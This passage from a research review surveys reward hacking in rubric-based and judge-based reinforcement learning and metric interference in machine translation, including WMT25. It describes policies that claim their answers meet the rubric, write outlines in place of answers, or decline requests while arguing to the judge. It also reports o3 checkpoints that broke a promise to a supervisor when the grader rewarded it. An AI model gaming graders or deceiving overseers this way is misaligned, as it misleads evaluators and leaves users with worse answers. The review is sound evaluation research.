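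This reversal was milder than the one on the researchers' own prompts, perhaps because the policy's HealthBench answers grew only to 3,444 characters. The researchers suggest instead that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content. But that balance can't explain the smaller drop in ratings, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges without rubrics never saw them.

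The judges without rubrics had biases too. Their instructions listed conciseness as one of the five qualities to rate and told them to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness counted false claims, so a longer answer could get a lower rating even if the same proportion of its claims were true. When a policy met more of the "should contain" criteria, it tended to make more false claims, but the share of its claims that were false didn't rise. A patient might still be worse off with four false claims than with two. There is strong evidence that the trained policy became wordy, but only weak evidence that each of its claims became less reliable. No physicians compared the two sets of answers.

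### Answers that vouch for themselves

The errors in the Scale AI study were mostly near misses. Some policies learn a cruder trick and tell the judge that the answer is good. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in *OPD Before RL* while comparing two ways to prepare a small model for reinforcement learning. In the first, the small model imitated complete answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view. In the second, on-policy distillation (OPD), the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both versions then trained by reinforcement learning on science prompts from RubricHub, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

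One prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The output of the policy first trained to imitate answers said that it had presented the derivation, that it was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." It got full marks without including the derivation. The policy first trained with on-policy distillation wrote out formulas and got 0.648.

A keyword search flagged claims of this kind in 75.2% of the first policy's answers after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 1.7% of the second's. The researchers had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers, with new instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that supported each credit.

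| Policy | Shortcut | Flagged answers | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Claims of correctness | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning | Claims of correctness | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| Imitation with a changed prompt, then reinforcement learning | Outlines instead of answers | 42.6% | 0.677 | 0.362 |

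The first policy lost more than half of its score. Only the flagged answers were regraded, so the loss averages 0.57 per flagged answer. The second policy lost very little, but only 1.7% of its answers were regraded, so its score could hardly have fallen. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the stricter instructions would also have lowered the scores of honest answers.

Qwen3-32B was the judge both times, so the model could detect the trick once its prompt mentioned it. The original prompt had asked only for a true or false verdict on each criterion. A grader's weaknesses can therefore come from its prompt as well as from the model, and changing the prompt may be enough to expose an inflated score. However, the researchers had to notice the trick before they could write instructions against it.

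The habit may have come from the imitation stage. The larger model was told to maximise its score under the rubric, so some of its answers may have claimed compliance alongside real content. Reinforcement learning could then have amplified the claims because they worked. In another run, the researchers asked the larger model for a complete answer without telling it to maximise the score. The resulting policy found a different shortcut and wrote outlines of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a numerical example and discuss the effects on performance but did neither itself, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30.

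These shortcuts can also stall training. By step 600 of the first run, all eight answers had full marks in 41.2% of the groups, because false credits had given empty answers the same score as real ones. The policy could learn nothing from the rubric scores in those groups.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained policies with several rubric-based reward models. Among the rival reward models that judged answers in pairs, the most accurate one produced a policy whose answers included statements that they met the requirements. That policy also did worse than the model before this training on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as word limits.

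In these cases the judge's weakness was accidental, so its effect is hard to separate from the rest of training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created the weakness on purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench conversations and added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer praised itself. Training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus. Most real judges probably favor self-praise less strongly than this, but the result shows that rewarding it can more than cancel the gains from the rest of the reward.

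The researchers tried four biases on each of two datasets, and the policy exploited them in six of the eight cases, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to find a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. In the two cases where it never found the bias, the feature rarely coincided with good answers.

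## Gains that also deceive other graders

The three-model panel in the Scale AI study rejected many points that GPT-4o-mini had awarded by mistake. A held-out grader that makes the same mistake (the shared error C) will also award the undeserved points.

### Why graders make the same mistakes

Language models from rival companies have similar architectures and train on much of the same public text, and some train on one another's output. As judges, they often also work from the same rubric and instructions. Kohli (2026) measured how independent such judges are in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their majority choice as correct.

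A panel of k judges is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. A panel of three with the same correlation would be worth 1.7.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 pairs, which would be expected to happen less than once if their errors were independent. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found a similar lack of independence on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers and the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

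Judges also seem to have similar preferences. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges with human raters on seven collections of essays, dialogues and assistant replies, all rated on ordered scales. The judges agreed with one another more than with the people in all seven. For one set of assistant replies, agreement averaged 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The human raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. The vendors' more expensive models repeated many of the cheaper ones' errors, so a stronger judge isn't necessarily more independent.

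None of these texts came from a policy trained against one of the judges, so they don't show whether the errors such a policy would learn to exploit are specific to its judge or shared by many.

### A policy that fooled its gold judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a March 2026 paper by researchers at Meta and Yale, describes a policy whose tricks worked on several judges. The researchers' gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned at length before scoring each answer from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its gradings to train smaller judges, which were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to give a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then learned to match its scores through reinforcement learning.

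The small judges supplied the rewards for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, graded the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. Judges that scored without reasoning led to ordinary overoptimisation. They ended up giving most policies full marks, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

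With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. These policies would have ranked as the best of all in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, which used the gold score as the measure of quality.

The researchers then read 100 of the Llama policy's outputs. The policy consistently declined the user's request and added text arguing to the judge that this was the right response. The gold judge had already been instructed to mark down outputs crafted to win a high score. The researchers added rules aimed at this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't catch it. Changing the prompt had exposed the self-praising science answers in *OPD Before RL*, but it didn't work here.

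The researchers varied the training judge to find out what made the difference. The agreement figures in the table compare the small judge with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, before any policy was trained against the small judge.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by gpt-oss-120b | 0.897 | Overoptimisation again |
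| 8B, reasoning, but trained only to match scores | 0.860 | Overoptimisation again |
| 8B, imitating short reasoning (about 40 tokens) | 0.799 | Worse overoptimisation than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, imitating medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 0.860 | Better, but below long reasoning on average |
| 8B, imitating long reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 0.893 | Kept rising |
| 4B, imitating long reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |

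As in the Scale AI study, a judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether its policies would succeed by the gold judge's standard. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed most closely, yet its policies failed, while the much smaller judge in the last row produced policies that succeeded. Success depended on exposing the judge to enough of the gold judge's reasoning.

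A likely explanation is that a judge trained to imitate another judge's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a policy that finds a weakness in the copy has found one in the original too. A judge trained only on the scores may reach them by a different route, so the original is less likely to share its errors on strange outputs. In terms of S = Q + C + E, imitating the reasoning would move some of the error from E to C. The researchers conclude that detailed supervision makes a judge more effective, but this is true only if the aim is a high score from gpt-oss-120b.

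### The same policy on a public benchmark

Blind spots copied from gpt-oss-120b can't fully explain the results on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. Its judge, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a baseline model, which is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for most of the other comparisons. The policy had not trained with this judge or this form of grading, and its training prompts came from a different source.

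| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that compares answers | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that scores answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The third row shows the policy whose outputs the researchers had inspected. This 8-billion-parameter model won nearly 90% of its creative-writing comparisons and finished above Gemini 2.5. It did much worse on the hard prompts, though it still scored higher than Nemotron, a far larger related model. The policy in the second row came from a smaller follow-up experiment in which the training judge compared pairs of answers. It also wrote text aimed at the judge, and it nearly matched o3 on both sets of prompts. Without the benchmark's style correction, it won 99.2%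 and 97.2% of its comparisons, more than any other model listed.

A leaderboard that reports only win rates would rank both policies among the best models of their time. Changing the judge, the prompts and the form of grading is sensible, but doing all three didn't prevent this. A gap like the one between 89.6% and 39.1% might make an organiser suspicious, but the second policy's results had no such gap. Anyone who read a few outputs would have seen the problem immediately, so publishing samples alongside scores would be an easy safeguard.

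The transfer was limited, since policies that started from the two Qwen models didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard-V2. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, so they may share more weaknesses than judges from different companies. Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard judge, would have been a stronger test, but the researchers preferred GPT-4.1 because its versions are more stable.

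### Higher coverage, worse answers

A held-out judge will also confirm a false gain if the rubric is at fault, as in the Scale AI study. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, examines this in clinical consultation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another company, then graded the trained model's HealthBench answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, and appropriateness is the score on the benchmark's physician-consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

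On average over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An 8-billion-parameter model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The same judge gave both scores to the same answers, so the difference must come from the criteria. Appropriateness also more than halved, from 33.7 to 14.4, when scored by GPT-5.6-luna, a stricter judge from OpenAI.

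The trained policy wrote about four times as much as the original model. When a parent wrote "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. In another case, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

A judge related to the training grader made the damage look much smaller:

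| Judge | Change in coverage | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.5 | −28.1 |
| Doubao-lite, from the training judge's family | +17.7 | −8.2 |

A developer who used Doubao-lite as the held-out grader would have seen a large gain with a modest downside. Before training, Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek failed the same answer on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria. After training, it was 44% to 46%. About two-thirds of the coverage gain under Doubao-lite doesn't appear under DeepSeek, though this figure is rough because it comes from subtracting one gain from the other and the judges use the scale differently.

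### Is the weighted sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the rubric's weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important decision by earning easy points elsewhere. The researchers tested this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by about a point, so the effects of the deletion and the needless test are too small to distinguish from noise.

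They then retrained the model with different rewards, keeping the medical criteria word for word wherever they changed only how the judge combined them.

| Change to the reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (weighted sum) | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Criteria grouped, with credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
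| One overall score from the full list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| One criterion added, on staying relevant to the request | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| *Original model, for comparison* | 54.1 | 26.6 |

Length isn't the main cause, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and a single overall score recovered slightly more. This is good evidence that the weighted sum causes some of the loss. But adding one criterion recovered almost as much as grouping, which also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation of their similar result, that the rubrics leave out important faults. The added criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement was to be expected. None of these changes fully restored appropriateness, and neither did the paper's remedy, protocol-level rubrics, which reached 36.8.

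### Where judges disagreed or preferred the trained policy

The researchers also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing. Two judges compared each policy's answers with the original model's, without a rubric or labels showing which model wrote which answer. The percentages below exclude ties and cases where swapping the order of the answers changed a judge's verdict. The last column uses four general criteria, such as relevance to the request and lack of repetition, so its medical figure differs slightly from the earlier one.

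| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, though DeepSeek's preference varied a lot between training runs. In writing, both overwhelmingly preferred the trained model, and appropriateness also rose, so the same kind of reward seems to have produced a real improvement. The researchers don't know why writing differed.

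In science, the judges almost completely disagreed. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also repetitive and partly off topic. DeepSeek judged the extra completeness worth the length, but GPT-5.6-luna did not. Readers might also differ, since a student revising for an exam might want the fuller answers more than a busy engineer would. Because held-out graders reward different qualities, a developer who tries several can find one that gives the model a high score.

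No physicians compared the medical answers. DeepSeek's agreement with physicians on HealthBench's consensus criteria was 0.62, close to the 0.65 among physicians themselves, but it fell to 0.45 on the criteria about complex responses, where agreement among physicians was 0.57. The size of the medical loss is therefore uncertain, but its direction is more certain because both judges found a loss with and without a rubric.

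### Aiming at graders in general

A policy can learn by trial and error to write text that fools a judge, even if it has no concept of a judge. A more capable model might instead infer that it is being graded and try to produce what the grader rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, call this reward-seeking, and their July 2026 post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip difficult software tests is hacking its reward even if it has no concept of a grader, while a reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

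The two are hard to tell apart when the grader and the user want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what a model believed about its grader:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one habit and another party wants the opposite. For example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones.
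2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the habit.

The researchers measure how often the model shows the habit when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, then subtract how often it does so when the preferences are reversed. If 90% of the first copy's programs used double quotation marks and 20% of the second copy's did, the gap would be 70 points in the grader's favour. The test includes the other party because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing. The researchers put the beliefs into training documents because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test.

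They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law as training went on. When two of those other parties conflicted with each other, how strongly the models favored one over the other changed comparatively little, so a growing tendency to obey whatever the documents described doesn't fully explain the change.

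A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could complete the task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports. On the promise task, the late checkpoint could appear more or less honest than the early one, depending on what it inferred the grader would reward.

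Højmark and colleagues tested the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. For one coding habit, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in a version of Kimi K2.5. They also trained three models to please a known party. The method identified all three on short Python problems, but on three other evaluations the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

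The trend across the o3 run was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two. In some settings, the models seldom recalled the beliefs from the documents, which would make the measured gaps smaller than the real ones. All the checkpoints come from a single run, and the results may not hold outside coding or after safety training.

On benchmarks, a reward-seeking policy could adapt to a grader it had never trained against if it could guess what that grader rewards. A published rubric would make guessing easier. This might produce better answers if the grader is accurate, but if the grader is flawed, the policy might exploit the flaws from the start, and a second grader known to reward the same things would offer little protection. The experiment didn't measure this, because its documents described graders of code and its tasks included no unfamiliar LLM judge.

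## Machine translation systems trained on the metrics that rank them

The studies of medical advice and chat relied mostly on language models to check a policy's answers. WMT, the yearly translation contest, also pays people to evaluate translations. Its organisers rank the entries with automatic metrics, and annotators then score the leading ones. In 2025, a system trained on closely related metrics came first in almost every automatic ranking but rarely in the human rankings.

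### From five metrics to one rank

The 2025 contest, WMT25, compared 60 systems. Teams submitted 36 of them, and the organisers added 24 others, mostly well-known language models. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe the automatic ranking, AutoRank, which combines five metrics:

- GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, two LLM judges that score a translation without a reference, using a prompt called GEMBA-ESA
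- XCOMET-XL and MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL, two learned metrics that also use a reference translation
- CometKiwi-XL, a learned metric that needs no reference

The organisers average each metric's scores over all paragraphs, then put the averages on a common scale:

z = (x − median) / (best − 25th percentile)

The median, the best score and the 25th percentile come from all the systems for that language pair. Using the 25th percentile instead of the worst score keeps one very poor system from shrinking the differences between the others. The organisers rank the systems by the mean of their five z-values, then rescale these means so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets the number of systems.

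*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gives each metric's scores. The table applies the formula to two of the 37 systems that translated English into Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT is a 7-billion-parameter entry from Tencent.

| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy, scaled | Gemini, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
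| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | −5.7 | −7.6 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| GEMBA-ESA, Command A | 76.3 | 79.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| GEMBA-ESA, GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.5 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| **Mean** | | | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The worst system had a mean of about −1.68. Scaling the range from 0.62 to −1.68 onto ranks 1 to 37 gives Gemini an AutoRank of 5.6, behind Shy and six other systems.

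Shy's lead came from the three learned metrics. Both LLM judges scored Gemini higher, but they supply only two of the five scores. The split was similar for English to Czech, where GPT-4.1 gave Gemini 91.5 and Shy 89.4, while XCOMET-XL gave Gemini 0.574 and Shy 0.639. GPT-4.1 also competed, but as a judge it scored Gemini slightly above its own translations in both language pairs.

AutoRank also helped determine which systems received human evaluation. The organisers could afford to evaluate about 18 systems per language pair. They took the eight best constrained systems, meaning openly available models with at most 20 billion parameters, and filled the other places in AutoRank order. Another 15 language pairs had no human evaluation, so Shy's first places there are based only on the metrics.

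### What the annotators found

Annotators scored translations in 16 language pairs. For 14 pairs, they marked each error as minor or major and then gave the paragraph a score from 0 to 100, a protocol called Error Span Annotation (ESA). For English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, they also sorted the errors into categories, and a formula turned the errors into a penalty, so a perfect translation scores 0. The annotators ranged from professional translators to paid native speakers with a good record on earlier tasks.

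A system's human rank is a range that starts at its position by average score and extends in both directions until it reaches a system whose scores differ significantly.

Shy had the best AutoRank in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. In the annotators' rankings, its rank range included first place in only two of the 16 pairs, English–Italian and English–Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the machine systems, alone or tied, in 14 pairs. The ranks below count a professional human translation as a competitor.

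| Language pair | System | AutoRank | Human score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 79.9 | 8–12 |
| English–Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 85.8 | 2–4 |
| English–Estonian | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 70.3 | 5–6 |
| English–Estonian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 78.8 | 2 |
| English–Korean | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | −2.5 | 1–3 |
| English–Korean | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | −2.7 | 1–3 |

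Other systems fell too, and Kocmi and colleagues note that at least some of them had used metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations. Laniqo, which used metrics to choose, had the second-highest XCOMET-XL score for English–Czech, behind only Shy, but the annotators ranked it 17th to 19th out of 20. Both LLM judges had scored it lowest of the systems in the human evaluation, so the organisers could have seen the problem by looking at those scores separately.

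On English–Japanese, the correlation between two annotators' scores for the same translations averaged only 0.28, and English–Czech had a single annotator. Such noise in the human scores could swap closely ranked systems in one language pair, but it would not lower the same system's rank in most pairs.

English–Egyptian Arabic had the largest gap. Annotators gave Shy 3.2 out of 100, Gemini 60.6 and the professional translation 78.5. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Metrics such as CometKiwi have no input specifying which language the translation should be in. The GEMBA-ESA prompt names the target language, yet the two LLM judges gave Shy about 76 on average and the professional translation 73. Because the graders shared this error, a second or third judge would not have revealed it.

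Training on metrics may not have caused the loss of dialect, since much of the Arabic text available for training is in Standard Arabic. IRB-MT, which prompts a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model without further training, had a poor AutoRank of 11.1, but the annotators gave it 51.9. They probably evaluated it only because the organisers had reserved places for constrained systems.

### Tencent's reward

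The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes the models behind Shy. Tencent trained them with GRPO, using a reward with four terms:

- the score from XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of the contest's XCOMET-XL
- a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3, with a prompt adapted from GEMBA
- a terminology term, which measures how many of the key words in the reference also appear in the translation
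- a penalty for repetition

Tencent added the terminology term because XCOMET might miss wrong technical terms. It added the penalty because models tended to repeat themselves late in training, which could make the training collapse.

The contest entry seems to have used the same main rewards. Kocmi and colleagues say that Shy trained with GRPO on XCOMET-XXL and on GEMBA with DeepSeek-V3, and suggest this may be one reason for the gap between the two rankings. They don't mention the terminology term or the penalty. Their overview of the entries lists preference tuning for Shy instead of reinforcement learning, so some details of its training remain unclear.

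Tencent also used metrics to filter its training data. In all, four of the contest's five metrics had a close relative somewhere in the training:

| Contest metric | Relative in Hunyuan-MT's training |
|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | XCOMET-XXL, as a reward |
| GEMBA-ESA with GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 with GEMBA prompts, as a reward and a data filter |
| GEMBA-ESA with Command A | The same |
| CometKiwi-XL | CometKiwi, as a data filter |
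| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | None reported |

The organisers included GEMBA-ESA partly to reduce the ranking's bias towards systems that use metrics to choose their translations, but then found that some participants had used it directly as a reward model. Kocmi and colleagues had warned of this in the preliminary ranking. They also cautioned that averaging several learned metrics offers limited protection, because the metrics' scores are often highly correlated.

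The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* says that the models ranked first in 30 of 31 language pairs at WMT25, which matches the automatic ranking but not the human one. Tencent's own tests also used XCOMET-XXL, the training grader. On translation between Mandarin and minority languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, Hunyuan-MT-7B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on XCOMET-XXL, by 0.608 to 0.581, but lost on CometKiwi, by 0.416 to 0.542. The XCOMET-XXL lead could be a gain specific to that grader, although either metric may be unreliable for these languages. On a standard test set of translations mostly out of English, Hunyuan-MT-7B led on both metrics.

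### Gains that annotators confirmed

Shy was still a very good translation system for its size. It finished in the top group among constrained entries in 10 language pairs. Annotators gave its English-to-Russian translations 80.2, second to Gemini and ahead of GPT-4.1 at 76.2. Its English-to-Chinese translations scored 88.2, ahead of Gemini at 83.8.

A separate check on English–Serbian supports the same conclusion. A translation researcher re-annotated 40 documents, marking especially natural phrasing as well as errors. Gemini, Shy and the professional translation came out best when both counted. Of the fifteen paragraph translations with no errors, seven were Gemini's, five were Shy's and three were the professional's.

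These results show that the system translates well, but not that the metric rewards are the reason. Tencent had also trained it on 1.3 trillion tokens of multilingual text and about 3 million translated pairs. The contest didn't include a version from before reinforcement learning, so nobody can say how much the rewards added to the human score.

Cohere's entries come closer to a before-and-after comparison. The organisers collected translations from the ordinary Command A, and Cohere entered CommandA-WMT, a version with preference tuning that also compared candidate translations before choosing one. Annotators scored both in eight language pairs. AutoRank improved in all eight, while the human score rose in six and fell in two. Four of the pairs show the range:

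| Language pair | AutoRank, before → after (lower is better) | Human score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

In English–Czech, scores from both the metrics and the annotators improved clearly. In English–Italian, the new version overtook Gemini on AutoRank, but annotators still scored it lower, 75.5 to 79.4. Cohere changed several things at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of optimising for a metric. It does show that such a system can improve for human readers in most languages while its automatic rank overstates the improvement.

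### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured the effect under controlled conditions in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They define metric interference as using the same or related metrics to both tune and evaluate a system. Normally, a metric M gives a translation the score M(x, h(x), r), where x is the source text, h(x) is the system's translation and r is the reference. Under interference, the score becomes M(x, h(x; M′), r), because the translation depends on M′, which is either M or a related metric.

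Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished translations, and indirect when it affects the system's weights through the choice of training data or a reward. Tencent's reward is therefore indirect interference. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more. They tested selecting translations and filtering training data, but not reinforcement learning.

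For direct interference, they used minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system writes 20 candidate translations, and the metric scores each one against the others, which are used in place of a reference. The system then outputs the candidate with the highest average score. Like best-of-n, this doesn't change the model's weights. The baseline was greedy decoding, which writes a single translation by taking the most probable token at each step.

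These results are for Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, translating from English into Chinese. BLEURT is another learned metric, and chrF is a formula that counts the character sequences a translation shares with the reference.

| Score | Greedy | Chosen by COMET | Chosen by BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
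| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |

Choosing translations with COMET raised their COMET score by 1.16 points. Between ordinary systems, people would prefer the one with a lead that large more than 90% of the time. But the BLEURT score fell slightly, and scores on the two overlap metrics fell by around 4 points. The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because a good paraphrase shares fewer characters with the reference. Earlier human evaluations found that this kind of decoding improves translations. These results are for English–Chinese, which Pombal and colleagues chose because it showed the effects most strongly. In the other three language directions, the learned metrics agreed with one another.

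The CometKiwi and MetricX scores also improved, which could be due to better translations or to errors that these metrics share with COMET. To separate the two, the researchers compared changes in COMET and chrF on individual translations. They first replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, which improved the system without using a metric. COMET and chrF then moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. When COMET chose the translations, agreement fell to about 63%, and many more translations improved on COMET but got worse on chrF. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

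Choosing translations by BLEURT distorted the relationship between COMET and chrF in a similar way, though less strongly, and BLEURT and COMET scores had a correlation of 0.75. A metric related to the one used for selection or training is therefore a poor held-out grader. At WMT25, MetricX also ranked Shy first in Egyptian Arabic and Czech, which may not be independent evidence of quality even though Tencent reported no use of MetricX in training. Pombal and colleagues found the same kind of distortion between COMET and human scores in WMT24 data. A version of Tower-v2 that used COMET to choose its translations came first in all 11 WMT24 language pairs by metric scores, but not by human scores.

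Replacing COMET with another single metric didn't help much. When the researchers compared that version of Tower-v2 with its rivals, COMET's agreement with the human ranking was 0.828 out of 1, about the same as MetricX's 0.822 and xCOMET's 0.820. They also propose MINTADJUST, a correction that predicts the score the affected metric would have given without the interference.

LLM judges had the same problem. In a Chinese-to-English test, the researchers used two of them, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, to choose the translations.

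| Score | Greedy | Chosen by Prometheus 2 | Chosen by InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 | 3.54 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| InstructScore (closer to 0 is better) | −6.07 | −5.99 | −4.86 |
| COMET | 81.58 | 80.78 | 81.00 |
| chrF | 49.80 | 46.99 | 47.24 |

Selecting translations with either judge raised that judge's score a lot and the other judge's score a little, while COMET and chrF fell. A developer who selected translations with one judge and checked them with the other would have seen an improvement even though both COMET and chrF had dropped.

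Data filtering did less harm. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 80,000 translated examples, chosen from a pool of 10 million either at random or by the highest scores on one metric.

| Examples chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 76.78 | 24.36 |
| CometKiwi | **72.99** | 73.23 | 2.59 | 79.28 | 26.57 |
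| xCOMET | 68.54 | **74.75** | 3.30 | 77.51 | 26.13 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | **2.44** | 78.74 | 24.04 |

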